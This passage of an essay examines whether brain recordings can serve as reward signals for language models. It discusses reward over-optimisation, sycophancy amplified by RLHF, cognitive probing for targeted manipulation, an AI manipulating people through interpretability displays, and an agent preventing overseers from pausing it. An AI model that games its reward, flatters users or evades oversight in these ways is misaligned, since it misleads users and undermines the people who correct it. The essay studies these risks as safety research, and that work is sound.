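E[value | score] = score × Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(noise))

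With a correlation of 0.5, a quarter of any gain in the score is real and the rest is luck, but the real part never becomes negative.

The result changes if some feature of an answer raises the decoded score but lowers the true value. Suppose someone asks a chatbot about their plan to open a café, and the rent is higher than the expected income. An honest answer would mention this, while a flattering one would call the plan visionary. Assume that 2% of the chatbot's answers are flattering, and that flattery raises the decoded score by 2 standard deviations and lowers the true value by 2. The table shows what happens as the search gets longer.

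| Answers to choose from | Average score of the chosen answer | Chance that it is flattering | Its average true value | True value if no answers flattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 2% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 13% | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 2.9 | 46% | 0.1 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.9 | 84% | −0.6 | 1.6 |

The score keeps rising, but the café owner would be better off with a random answer than with the highest-scoring of 1,000. An ordinary test of the decoder on randomly chosen answers would barely show the problem, because so few of them contain flattery that it only reduces the correlation between score and value from 0.50 to 0.39. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) makes the same point with a smaller example, in which the original model produces the bad output 2% of the time and the reward looks informative until training begins.

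Random errors can also do damage if extreme ones are common enough. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models a measure as the goal plus an error. When the error is normally distributed, the effect of Goodhart's law is weak. When the error follows a power law with a heavier tail than the goal's, the highest scores become negatively correlated with the goal. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reports that optimisation remains useful when the goal has the heavier tail.

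Scalp recordings could plausibly produce extreme errors, because clenching the jaw can generate a far larger voltage than any reaction to a sentence. If one recording in 100 contained a burst of muscle activity that the decoder mistook for intense approval, the highest-scoring of 100 answers would owe its score to such a burst 63% of the time. Developers could limit the damage by capping the score or averaging over several readers. Neither step would remove the advantage of flattery, because readers really do react favourably to it.

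### Over-optimisation and sycophancy in systems trained on ratings

Gao and colleagues measured this effect in language models. Asking people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a "gold" standard in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict which answers the gold model would score higher. They then optimised answers for a small model's score and scored the results with the gold model. The small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

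When the system picked the best of n answers, the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

Here d measures how far the search has moved from the model's usual answers, α is the initial rate of improvement, and β is the rate at which over-optimisation erodes it. R peaks when d reaches α/(2β), and the gain disappears at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

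Larger reward models and more data delayed the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. Brain datasets may be too small for this reason, since the data is expensive to collect. BLID, the dataset from the image-generation study, has 1,300 trials in total. A newer reward model might learn from fewer examples, but EEG labels would be much noisier than the labels in Gao's experiment, which came from a model and so had no errors from fatigue or misreading.

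These results date from 2022 and come from models based on GPT-3. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) cites the same rise and fall in direct preference optimisation, a later training method. Sources disagree on how general the pattern is. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes it as inevitable for a broad class of methods that select among finished answers. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites an analysis in which steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement are also possible. In its counterexample, a reward model gives every answer exactly one point too many, so the scores are all wrong but the ranking is perfect, and no amount of selection does harm. Developers therefore need to know which answers a measure overrates, as well as how accurate it is on average.

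Ratings seem to overrate agreement. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to affirm what a user believes even when the belief is false or unwise. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes it worse. For a system that picks the best of N answers, the change in the rate of agreement is

N × Cov(A, U^(N−1))

where A is 1 if an answer agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't, and U is the share of the original model's answers that score no higher. So agreement increases if it is more common among the highest-scoring answers. Training with a reward and a drift penalty follows a similar rule. With weak optimisation, what matters is whether agreeing answers have a higher average reward than corrections. With strong optimisation, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can be enough, even if corrections do better on average.

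For example, suppose a model agrees with a user's false claim in 20% of its answers, and every agreeing answer earns one more point than every correction. With a drift penalty β of 1, the best model under this reward would agree 40% of the time. Cutting β to a third would raise this to 83%. The increase is much smaller if the original model rarely agrees with the false claim. If it had agreed only once in 1,000 answers, the weaker penalty would still keep agreement to about 2%.

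Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favoured agreement, which shifted the model's behaviour in every configuration they tested. They also cite a 2025 account in which OpenAI blamed a model's worsened behaviour on overweighting short-term signals of user preference. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), too much training on feedback can make models sycophantic, wordy or rigid even without measurable exploitation of the reward.

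There is good reason to think that some brain reactions would also favour agreement. Error-related potentials and N400 responses are reactions to the unexpected, and a café owner who is sure the plan is sound will probably be surprised to read that the rent is too high. If a decoder treats that surprise as a sign of error, and training penalises perceived errors, the model will learn to avoid correcting people. The chatbot study was unlikely to reveal this problem in its decoder for false statements, because the researchers discarded the trials in which readers disagreed with them about what was true.

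### No test with a brain-derived reward

No published study appears to have tested whether a brain-derived reward breaks down under strong optimisation. *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* comes closest, and it takes the steady rise in image ratings as a sign that the signal stays informative as the images improve. But its image generator accepted the first image that the decoder judged satisfactory and never searched for the one with the highest possible score, which is where one would expect the reward to break down.

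The fNIRS research hasn't reached live training on the signal either. Santaniello and colleagues left it to future work, and the later study used only stored recordings.

A large-scale system would optimise for a signal several steps removed from what people want. Under Donoso's plan, a model would predict the decoder's score, the decoder would estimate the person's reaction, and the reaction would be only partial evidence of what the person values. An AI system could exploit errors at any of these steps, and each would need a different fix.

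An experiment could test whether the system is exploiting the model that predicts decoded scores, the decoder, or people's reactions themselves. Researchers would record EEG while people read chatbot answers, train a model to predict the decoded scores, and use it to choose the best of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 new answers. New readers would then read the chosen answers while their EEG was recorded, and well-informed judges would assess the same answers without time pressure. If the predicted scores rose with the number of answers to choose from but the readers' decoded scores did not, the system would be exploiting the prediction model. If both rose while the judges' assessments fell, the fault would lie in the decoder or in the reactions themselves. Asking the readers how they had felt would help to distinguish these two. The experiment could use existing equipment.

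### Hard to fake and hard to resist

The main argument for expecting brain signals to do better is that people can't easily control them. The argument is sound when the concern is annotators who click without reading or who praise whatever the researchers seem to favour.

But over-optimisation can happen even when the annotator is honest. The café owner's pleasure at the word "visionary" is sincere, but the chatbot has learned to cause it without giving good advice. The owner can't fake this signal but can't withhold it either, so it is a poor defence against a system optimised to produce it.

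People resist influence largely by thinking about it. After a few seconds, a user rating a chatbot's answer may notice that it contains no figures, remember that the same chatbot praised a terrible plan last month, and rate the answer two out of five. A decoder that reads only the first 800 milliseconds of the user's response would miss this thinking, so developers would be training on the initial reaction, which flatterers and advertisers already try to influence.

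However, a brain recording might capture suspicion that a rating misses. Someone may feel slightly suspicious of heavy praise and still rate it highly, out of politeness or because the suspicion is too vague to justify a low rating. Whether first reactions to flattery contain more pleasure or more suspicion is an empirical question, and the answer probably varies between people and with the skill of the flattery. Optimisation would favour skilful flattery, since it would select for pleasure without suspicion.

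The argument that brain signals are involuntary supports using them to guard against lazy or insincere annotators. It gives much less support to the fifth premise, because there the pressure on the signal comes from the AI system.

### Cognitive probing

An AI system can provoke informative reactions instead of waiting for them. *Cognitive and Affective Probing for Neuroergonomics* (Krol and Zander, 2019) describes a technique called cognitive probing, in which a computer does something to learn from the user's brain response. It might show notifications at different moments, find out which ones increase the user's workload, and hold those back when the user is busy. The computer learns this rule for each person, so nobody has to program it in advance.

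Zander's cursor experiment similarly used each jump as a probe. The German science news service idw reported that the cursor needed an average of 27 jumps to reach the target in the first round and 13 in later rounds.

A system can use the same method on emotions. Krol and Zander imagine a book that monitors its reader's brain activity, works out which character the reader likes best, and rewrites the coming chapters accordingly. They warn that such a system could enter a feedback loop and drive people towards extreme emotions, and they want safeguards. They also note that a computer can hide its probes among ordinary events, and that people may be unable to suppress their responses.

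Probing makes a weak decoder more dangerous than its accuracy suggests. Suppose a system tests which of two political messages appeals more to a particular person, using a decoder that is right 62% of the time, the accuracy reached in the chatbot study for false statements. If the decoder's errors are independent, a majority vote over about 100 reactions will be right 99% of the time. At 52% accuracy, the average for agreement and disagreement, the system would need about 1,700 reactions to be right 95% of the time. Someone scrolling through short posts could produce that many within days. However, the 52% may have been due to chance, in which case no number of reactions would be enough.

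In DataRoot Labs' interview *Prof. Dr. Zander on the Transformative Impact of Passive BCIs and AI*, Zander himself warns that social networks could collect users' reactions to political content and use them for highly targeted manipulation, which could amount to a form of mind control. He doubts that laws can fully protect people who hand over the data willingly. He would rather make users aware of the risk so they can, for instance, switch the system off before reading political news.

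That advice depends on people knowing when they are reading something political. A system that probes for reactions to crime stories, football and food prices might infer a lot about someone's politics without showing them any politicians. Users also have to remember to switch the device off, and the network can collect data whenever they forget.

Zander's technical safeguard has a similar gap. According to his university's profile of him, BTU Cottbus-Senftenberg's *A cartoon vision became research*, his team wants the user's device to process the signals and pass on only interpreted states such as "surprise" or "joy". This would stop a company from searching the raw recordings for other information. But a social network could still learn which posts make someone angry from the label "anger" and the time it was recorded.

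An AI system can manipulate people without lies or hidden messages. The legal scholar Nita Farahany, in remarks published by the Carnegie Council, describes how an algorithm can give people more and more of what they have shown they prefer until it seems to make up their entire world. A system that maximises favourable reactions can raise the decoded score either by finding content that a person already likes or by gradually changing the person so that they like content that is easy to supply.

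### Read-only and write access

niplav's distinction between reading from the brain and writing to it helps to sort these dangers. niplav argues that limiting an AI system's write access to a few brain regions wouldn't make it safe, because the brain isn't modular and didn't evolve to withstand attacks on its neurons. People do have some defences against manipulative speech and text, since other humans have been trying to manipulate them for as long as there have been humans.

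A read-only interface removes the danger of direct takeover. An EEG cap can't stimulate the brain, so the system can influence the user only through their eyes and ears, where those defences apply.

An AI system with read-only access would be limited to ordinary persuasion, but it would have unusually good information. niplav notes that such a system could still learn about human psychology more quickly. It could test a sentence, see the reaction a second later and try another, while a human con artist has to rely on facial expressions. People's defences against persuasion developed against opponents who couldn't do this.

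niplav also describes what security researchers call a side-channel attack. If someone uses software to inspect an AI system's inner workings, a sufficiently capable system might arrange those workings so that the display itself manipulates the viewer, for example by suggesting that the system is suffering because it isn't free to interact with the world. This could happen with or without a brain interface, but a record of the viewer's reactions would show the system which displays were most effective.

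Read-only access also doesn't solve the problem of an AI system that benefits from getting rid of its overseer. niplav raises this problem in relation to people who can override an AI system's decisions. If a reaction can pause an agent, as in the scheme for checking payments, an agent that pursues its goal single-mindedly has a reason to prevent the reaction or to make sure nobody is wearing the cap.

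The boundary is also less firm in commercial products than in theory. Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) mention two sleep headbands, the FRENZ Brainband and the Elemind headband, that monitor EEG and play sounds intended to change brain activity, all without an implant. Customers presumably want this, but the headbands show that a cap and a speaker can form a closed loop. A cap and a chatbot can too, though that loop is slower and works through the meaning of what the chatbot says. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that users can't observe how a system interprets their signals, which makes it hard for them to tell when the system is using those signals against them.

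### Partial remedies

The most direct remedy is to ask people to confirm a reaction before it counts. After a strong favourable response, the chatbot could ask the café owner, ideally the next day, whether they want more answers like that one. This restores the deliberation that the recording left out and moves the signal closer to a reflective preference. In the example with 100 answers, if people rejected 80% of the flattering winners and none of the others, flattery's share of the accepted answers would fall from 46% to about 15%. *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* similarly argues in its discussion of ethics that such systems should not replace deliberate decisions.

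However, asking users for confirmation removes much of the convenience of a passive interface. Developers could ask for it only when the score is unusually high, because over-optimisation is most likely then. Confirmation would still fail with people who continue to enjoy the flattery after thinking about it.

Another possibility is to combine several signals, which *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) suggests as a way to make a measure more robust. If a second measure is as accurate as the brain score and has independent errors, averaging the two raises the true value of the best of 100 answers from 1.25 to about 1.6, provided that no answers flatter. If flattery inflates the second measure just as much, averaging reduces the random noise but not the effect of flattery, so flattery's advantage grows from 2 standard deviations to 2.5. If the second measure correctly gives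 flattering answers lower scores, the advantage shrinks to about 0.6. A rating from the same flattered person a few seconds later may not be independent enough, but an accountant's check of the café's finances would be.

Developers can also optimise less. In the flattery example, the best of 10 answers was better than the best of 100. The usual drift penalty limits how far training changes the model, but in Gao's experiments it only had the same effect as stopping early and didn't produce a better model for the same amount of drift. To know when to stop, developers need some independent evidence of true value.

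*Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes using such evidence to decide how many candidates the system may choose from. Developers would take a set of answers with known quality and estimate how true value changes with an answer's rank. In the flattery example, answers with scores between 1 and 2 have an average true value of 0.55, but those with scores above 3 average −0.4. An audit would reveal this reversal if it included enough of the top answers. Only four or five answers in 1,000 score above 3, so a small random sample would probably miss them.

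If developers know which feature the measure overrates, they can penalise it. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from increasing sycophancy. A similar penalty could lower the neural score of answers that praise the user, but developers would have to identify praise reliably, and the system could learn to exploit another feature that they had not thought to penalise.

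It may be safest to leave brain reactions out of the reward. Developers could train a model on ratings, then record people's reactions to the finished version to see whether it provokes distress or unease that the ratings missed. A signal that the system never optimises for can't lose its meaning in this way. But if developers tested ten versions of the model and released the one with the best reactions, that selection would itself optimise for the signal.

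## Cost, consent and cheaper alternatives

The sixth premise is that brain recordings are worth their cost and that cheaper methods wouldn't achieve as much. A developer could accept the other five premises and still decide against EEG, because an annotator who reacts to a sentence can usually report the reaction by pressing a button.

### How much usable information a recording adds

Hubinger wanted to compare half an hour of brain recording with half an hour of typing. The recording produces far more raw data. A cap with 64 electrodes, each recording 500 16-bit readings a second, produces about 115 megabytes in that time, but nearly all of it is unrelated to what the person thinks of the text.

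If two states are equally common and a decoder identifies each with accuracy p, the formula used earlier for false statements simplifies to 1 − H(p) bits per reading, where H(p) is the binary entropy, the uncertainty that remains after the reading. A reading provides about 0.08 bits at 66%, the calibration accuracy for true and false statements in the chatbot study, and 0.29 bits at 80.7%, the accuracy for satisfaction with images. A button press that is right 99% of the time provides 0.92 bits.

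Combining repeated readings improves accuracy, but slowly. A majority vote needs about 25 independent readings to be right 95% of the time if each reading is 66% accurate, or seven if each is 80.7% accurate. In practice, the 25 readings would have to come from 25 people or 25 similar sentences.

Suppose an annotator spends Hubinger's half hour reading four words a second, and the average sentence has 20 words. They would read 360 sentences. If they also press a button to mark each sentence as good or flawed, and this takes a second, they would read 300. If they instead compare pairs of 300-word answers and spend 15 seconds on each decision, they would finish about 11 pairs.

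| Feedback collected in 30 minutes | Bits if half the sentences are flawed | Bits if one sentence in 20 is flawed |
|---|---|---|
| One EEG reading per sentence, 66% accurate | 27 | 5 |
| One EEG reading per sentence, 80.7% accurate | 105 | 21 |
| One button press per sentence, 99% accurate | 276 | 73 |
| One button press per pair of answers, 99% accurate | 10 | 10 |

EEG beats ordinary comparisons in three of the four cases, which supports Zander's argument that continuous feedback is denser than ratings. But pressing a button for every sentence beats EEG in all four. Much of EEG's advantage over comparisons comes from getting feedback on each sentence instead of the whole answer, and developers can collect that feedback without electrodes.

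The EEG figures are also too high for ordinary reading, where the decoders would probably do worse, because they reached those accuracies on words shown one at a time and on images viewed just before a button press. A person who typed comments for the whole half hour at 40 words a minute would produce around 7,000 bits, based on the mathematician Claude Shannon's estimate of roughly one bit per letter of English. Only some of that information would concern the quality of the text.

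A recording's value to a developer depends mostly on how much it adds to the information they already have. Harada and Oseki come closest to measuring this. Their decoder's accuracy rose from 79.3% with text alone to 82.9% with EEG. That is an increase from 0.26 to 0.34 bits per comparison, so the EEG contributed about 0.08 bits.

### Ordinary use, several scales and single words

EEG looks better when the alternative is no feedback at all. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 1–3% of users ever click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and earlier evidence that asking too often makes users less satisfied. If 2% of answers receive a reliable click, clicks provide an average of about 0.018 bits per answer. A headset that provided 0.08 bits per answer would provide more overall if about a quarter of users wore one. That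 would require many headsets, but a company that already sold them for another purpose might get the data almost free.

A recording could also measure several things at once. *Decoding Workload and Agreement From EEG During Spoken Dialogue With Conversational AI* (2026) argues for decoding both mental workload and agreement while someone talks to a chatbot, on the grounds that explicit ratings carry little information and come after the event. Five independent scales at 66% accuracy would provide about 0.38 bits, less than half of what one button press provides. The scales probably wouldn't be independent, because all five would come from the same scalp, and a tense reader might score high on most of them. Workload may be more useful as a check on ratings, since a developer could give less weight to ratings made while the annotator was overloaded.

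Feedback on single words can provide more information than any verdict on the whole answer. If one word in a 300-word answer is wrong, identifying it provides log₂ 300, or about 8.2, bits. However, an annotator who has noticed the wrong word can click on it, which gives the same information without a brain-computer interface.

Some people can't click a button, including many of the intended users of the interface in *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*. EEG could help them even if it works less well than a button, though it may have to work better than an eye tracker, which many people with severe paralysis can still use.

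### Finer ratings and written critiques

The cheapest alternative is to ask annotators better questions. A ten-point rating can provide at most 3.3 bits, and it provides less in practice because annotators don't use every point equally often and without error. Even one reliable bit is more than an EEG reading provides. Developers can also ask separately about accuracy, tone and confidence, or have annotators highlight the sentences they dislike.

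Richer questions can also capture part of the thinking behind a judgment. Mineault and colleagues describe ClickMe, a dataset in which people clicked on the parts of an image that mattered for identifying it. Vision models trained to focus on those parts relied less on fragile visual details, resisted some deliberate attempts to fool them, and corresponded more closely to neurons in the visual cortex. Clicks therefore provided the kind of benefit that Mineault and colleagues hope to get from brain data.

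When the annotator knows what is wrong, a written critique is even better. A comment such as "The second paragraph uses last year's tax rate" identifies the place, the error and the correction. It takes perhaps 20 seconds to write, and a language model can use it directly. Chang and colleagues list earlier work that trained models on what users do anyway, such as editing an answer, copying it or replying to it.

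Critiques can't capture a problem the annotator hasn't noticed or a doubt they can't put into words. EEG would have to show its advantage in these cases, but neither Harada and Oseki's study nor the one on the brain-guided image generator compared it with highlighting or critiques. An experiment could give two groups of annotators the same budget, have one group wear EEG caps and the other mark sentences, and test which group's data produced the better reward model.

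### Eye movements and the mouse

Gaze is the closest alternative to EEG because people also produce it without trying. In Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026), *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation*, 30 people each chose between the images in 60 pairs while a laboratory eye tracker recorded their gaze. About a second before the decision, their gaze began to shift towards the image they would choose. A classifier predicted the choice with 68% accuracy from how long and how often people looked at each image, without using where they looked last. The last look alone predicted the choice with 76% accuracy, but by then people may already have picked the image they were looking at.

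The researchers tested the classifier on people it hadn't been trained on, but the EEG decoders in the chatbot study had to be fitted to each reader. An eye tracker needs calibration too, but only to find where the person is looking. This takes about a minute and doesn't require anyone to label their opinions.

Papadopoulos and colleagues also predicted confidence. People who switched between the images more often tended to be less sure, and using the number of switches to identify high-confidence choices was 66% accurate, compared with 55% for always guessing "uncertain". Developers could use such predictions to give less weight to choices that were probably guesses. However, the participants had rated their own confidence by pressing one key, and a developer could ask annotators to do the same.

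Chang and colleagues used a much cheaper method, tracking gaze with ordinary webcams and recording mouse movements. The 59 participants were online workers who asked language models questions and chose between pairs of answers. A classifier that used only the text predicted their choices with 55% accuracy, and one that used gaze and mouse movements reached 64%. Removing the mouse data reduced accuracy more than removing the gaze data, partly because people have to scroll to read a long answer and tend to finish the ones they like.

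The 64% accuracy is probably too high, because Chang and colleagues picked the 50 most useful features using all the data, including the comparisons they later tested the classifier on. With every feature included, accuracy was 61%.

They then used the classifiers' predictions to tune eight small language models, and had GPT-4.1-mini score the answers from 1 to 10. Scores rose by 0.35 with the classifier that used mouse movements but not gaze, 0.19 with the one that used both, 0.12 with the text-only classifier, and 0.11 with the workers' own stated preferences. A guess at someone's preference is unlikely to be better training data than the preference itself. One likely reason for the result is that the classifiers gave a confidence level with each prediction and the workers didn't, so the researchers had to use a different training method for the stated preferences. Asking workers how sure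 they were might have removed the difference.

### Gaze that nobody recorded

Kiegeland and colleagues (2024) used recorded eye movements to build preference data for training language models with direct preference optimisation. Most preference datasets contain no eye-tracking data, so López-Cardona and colleagues (2025) used a model that predicts from the text how long a typical reader would spend on each word. They added these predictions to a reward model called GazeReward and reported better accuracy.

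People also pick up information from words next to the one they are looking at, mainly to the right in English. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling*, therefore spread each word's predicted reading time over its neighbours. On one dataset this raised accuracy from the earlier gaze method's 69.2% to 74.8%. That comparison doesn't show how much gaze adds to text alone. An equal spread to left and right reached 74.2%, so the uneven spread wasn't essential.

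Predicted gaze can't contain information about how a particular annotator reacted, because software calculates it from the text. If it helps, it must help the reward model make better use of the words it already has. This is a useful engineering result, but not evidence that recording people's reactions improves alignment.

*Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze* (2026) includes a control that the EEG studies could copy. The researchers trained a model that handles images and text on records of where people had looked, then trained it again with those records shuffled between examples. After shuffling, the model's attention no longer matched where people looked, but its accuracy was almost the same (55.8%, compared with 55.9% without shuffling). Any contribution the gaze data made to accuracy in that comparison therefore didn't depend on pairing each record with the right image.

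Pupil size and skin conductance are other options. Pupils widen with mental effort and excitement, but also when the screen gets darker. Skin conductance rises when someone sweats slightly, usually one to three seconds after an arousing event. By then, a person reading at a normal speed is four to twelve words further on. Both signals indicate how strongly someone reacted, but are poor indicators of whether the reaction was good or bad. EEG has much the same weakness, and a wristband that measures skin conductance is easier to put on than an EEG cap.

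### AI-generated feedback

AI feedback costs very little per judgment and needs no annotator present, so EEG has to offer something a language model can't. AI judges vary widely in how well they substitute for people. Harada and Oseki cite three experiments in which people disagreed with AI judgments up to 10%, 22% and 46% of the time. If the two answers to each question were equally common, those rates would correspond to about 0.53, 0.24 and 0.005 bits per judgment. Depending on the task, an AI judge can therefore be more informative than any of these EEG decoders or almost useless.

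Chang and colleagues found a case where using a model to predict people's preferences was almost useless. Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted which of two answers a worker would prefer with only 53% accuracy, and Gemma-4-31B with 55%. Both answers came from capable models and rarely contained obvious mistakes, so the choice probably depended on the worker's taste and existing knowledge. Implicit feedback is most promising for preferences like these, because a model can check a date without the user's help but can't detect a dislike of bullet points without some signal from the user.

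The accuracies for different signals come from different tasks, so they don't amount to a ranking:

| Signal | What it predicted | Accuracy | Bits per judgment | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | Whether a statement was true or false | 66% | 0.08 | 64 gel electrodes |
| EEG | Satisfaction with an image | 80.7% | 0.29 | EEG cap |
| Gaze | Which of two images a person chose | 68% | 0.10 | Laboratory eye tracker |
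| Gaze and mouse | Which of two answers a person preferred | 61–64% | 0.04–0.06 | Webcam and mouse |
| AI judge | Which of two answers a person preferred | 53–55% | Under 0.01 | None |

Harada and Oseki add that a model that supplies feedback must itself be aligned, which can't be assumed. Using human reactions avoids this circularity in principle, but Harada and Oseki's own decoder does so only partly, because it was built on a language model and got most of its accuracy from the text.

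### The price of a usable recording

Consumer EEG headbands with four or five sensors sell for a few hundred dollars, and headsets with 14 sensors for about $1,000. Laboratory systems with 64 gel electrodes, like the one in the chatbot study, typically cost tens of thousands of dollars. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that consumer headsets give only rough estimates of states such as stress or focus, and that muscle movement easily disrupts their readings.

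The position of the sensors matters as well as their number. A typical headband records from the forehead and around the ears. In the chatbot study, the average response to false statements was strongest over the centre and back of the head, where such a band has no sensors. The image study relied more on frontal electrodes. A headband could record from similar positions, but these also pick up the most activity from the eyes. A $300 device should not be expected to match the accuracy of either study.

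Setup labor may cost more than the hardware. A $1,000 headset that lasts for 1,000 hours of use costs a dollar an hour. If an annotator earns $20 an hour and spends 45 minutes of each session on fitting and calibration, the developer pays $15 per session before collecting any usable readings. Even if developers count only the extra cost of the cap, as Donoso suggests, they have to include this time and, if the electrodes need gel, a technician's pay.

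*Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) identifies the need to calibrate for each user as a limit on how far EEG feedback can scale. A decoder that worked on new people without calibration would lower the cost of this feedback far more than a cheaper headset would.

For training models directly on brain activity, Mineault and colleagues recommend recording a few people for tens or even hundreds of hours each, because the signal is otherwise lost in noise. This may be the best way to learn how brains process language, but it is a poor way to find out what people in general value, since the data would come from a handful of volunteers who can spare that much time.

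### Other uses for the money

Alignment research has a limited budget, and niplav thought that most of it would do more good outside brain-computer interfaces. The usual reply is that neurotechnology draws on different people. An electrode expert who doesn't work on brain interfaces for alignment probably won't take up the theory of reward models instead. This is a fair point about talent, but the money could fund either.

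The objection is more serious for larger projects. Recording 30 people while they read chatbot answers, with equipment a university already owns, would be cheap and could show whether EEG adds anything to ratings. Developing a new recording device just to train chatbots would be hard to defend before someone had done that experiment. Participants in the *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* wanted to keep exploring several approaches, including unlikely ones, because so much was uncertain. They also hoped that medical uses would attract outside investors, but noted that those investors might have different goals.

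The workshop write-up suggests that brain data could improve AI capabilities more than alignment, in which case the work perhaps shouldn't count as alignment research. The fMRI experiments that Mineault and colleagues review give this worry some support, since the success with speech models was a gain in capability, while the attempt most directly related to values had no detectable effect.

A working value signal would also have commercial uses, because a chatbot that learned from users' reactions would be more pleasant to use and so more profitable. The same is true of RLHF, so this isn't a decisive objection, but it is a reason to prefer alerts to a human overseer, which do little to make an AI system more capable, over a dense new reward signal, which might do a lot. Workshop participants considered keeping results confidential, but expected this to be difficult if other companies were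 developing the same technology or investors wanted access to it.

### Whether devices can arrive in time

The workshop participants saw a risk that the most useful neurotechnologies would arrive only after artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can). Hardware develops more slowly than software, and implanted devices also have to pass safety trials. For example, surgeons first tried using electrodes to restore some hearing in 1957, and the US Food and Drug Administration approved a cochlear implant for adults in 1984.

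Mineault and colleagues set a target of 10 bits a second for brain recordings, which matches their estimate of the information rate of human behaviour. They think methods such as implanted electrodes and functional ultrasound, which tracks blood flow with sound waves, might reach it. The reported rate for functional ultrasound in people was only 0.087 bits a second, though the recording covered a very small part of the brain. Recordings from a thin electrode array on the brain's surface yielded 45 bits a second when used to decode what the subject was viewing, but as of 2024 no one had used the array in humans.

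EEG avoids most of this delay because the caps already exist, but it lacks data, decoders that work on new people, and evidence that the signal adds anything to a rating. Researchers could make progress on all three within a few years. The alternatives would also improve in that time, and AI judges need no new equipment to improve.

### What annotators would reveal

An annotator who agrees to have their brain activity recorded while they judge chatbot answers may reveal more than their opinion of the answers. The recording can also show signs of tiredness, stress or epilepsy. A response to a familiar face or name can show that someone recognises it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe NeuroLM, an EEG foundation model that researchers have adapted to detect abnormal activity, classify sleep stages, recognise emotions and estimate workload. Another model, BrainLM, predicts age, anxiety and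 post-traumatic stress from fMRI.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues state that these systems can't read arbitrary thoughts. But decoders improve, and a company that keeps its recordings can analyse them again. Someone who consents in 2026 can't know what a decoder will extract in 2030. Deleting the raw recordings and keeping only the scores would greatly reduce this risk. Developers would be reluctant to delete them, because old recordings become more valuable when a better decoder appears.

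Consent is also harder to give freely at work. Suppose an annotation company pays $20 an hour, or $30 to those who wear a brain-recording cap. Someone behind on the rent might feel unable to refuse the extra $10, even if a student might treat it as a bonus. If competitors adopt the caps, the job without one may disappear. The essay *Superintelligence, Superintimate*, which defends brain interfaces for patients, warns that sharing neural data could eventually become a condition of employment or insurance.

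Once annotators are wearing the cap, a manager could use the workload decoder to find out who was daydreaming, and the annotators would have no way to check the result. Consent also matters more with these signals, because annotators can't hold back a reaction the way they can leave a question blank. If they worry about what their reactions reveal, the reactions will change, and the data will be worse as well as more intrusive.

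Speech implants for paralysed patients mainly decode the motor cortex, where the brain is already trying to produce an action. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* suggests limiting commercial devices to such regions unless the user gives informed consent to wider recording, because activity elsewhere can reflect private preferences and memories. This rule would require consent for most passive evaluation, since a value signal is meant to capture private preferences and EEG is too coarse to record from one region alone.

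The essay's other main safeguard, decoding signals on the device, resembles the one Zander's team wants. Neither protects the decoded output, and a list of sentences that upset a named worker is sensitive even without the voltage recordings.

### The law on neural data

In the European Union, the biggest obstacle is the AI Act. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in the workplace, even with their consent, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act defines emotion recognition in terms of biometric data, which includes data about physiological characteristics, so EEG very probably qualifies. Its preamble gives satisfaction, amusement, disgust and surprise as examples of emotions, and excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue.

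A company that decoded its annotators' satisfaction with chatbot answers would therefore probably be breaking the law. The law is less clear about a decoder that detects only whether someone has noticed an error. The company could call this a cognitive state, but a regulator might call it surprise, an emotion. The Act exempts AI systems built and used solely for scientific research, which should protect a university experiment with volunteers. It also exempts development work before a product goes on sale, and a company might argue that training a chatbot counts as such work. But the decoder is already in use on workers, even if the chatbot may still be in development.

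Recordings of identifiable people also fall under the EU's general data protection rules. Employers can rarely rely on consent under those rules, because regulators doubt that employees are free to refuse.

The United States has no comparable federal law on neural data, but at least four states have passed their own:

| State | What the law does | Does it help a paid annotator? |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado (2024) | Treats neural data as sensitive when a company uses it, or intends to use it, to identify someone | Probably not, as the privacy act excludes people acting as employees |
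| California (in force 2025) | Adds neural data to the sensitive information covered by its consumer privacy act | Yes, at larger businesses, with rights to see and delete data and limit its use |
| Montana (2025) | Extends its genetic privacy law to data from neurotechnology | Uncertain, as the law is aimed mainly at consumer products |
| Connecticut (in force July 2026) | Adds neural data to its list of sensitive data | Probably not, for the same reason as in Colorado |

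None of these laws bans an employer from asking workers to wear an EEG cap. California's definition also leaves out information inferred from non-neural data, so the neural provision would not cover a company that guessed the same preferences from mouse movements, although other privacy rules might. Chang and colleagues warn that their results could encourage companies to track users' mouse and eye movements without consent. Bhattacharjee and colleagues argue more broadly that California's privacy act and the EU's data protection rules control who receives data but do little to stop a system from using it to influence the person it came from.

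Chile has gone further, amending its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and information derived from it. In 2023 its Supreme Court ordered the headset maker Emotiv to delete data it had collected from a former senator.

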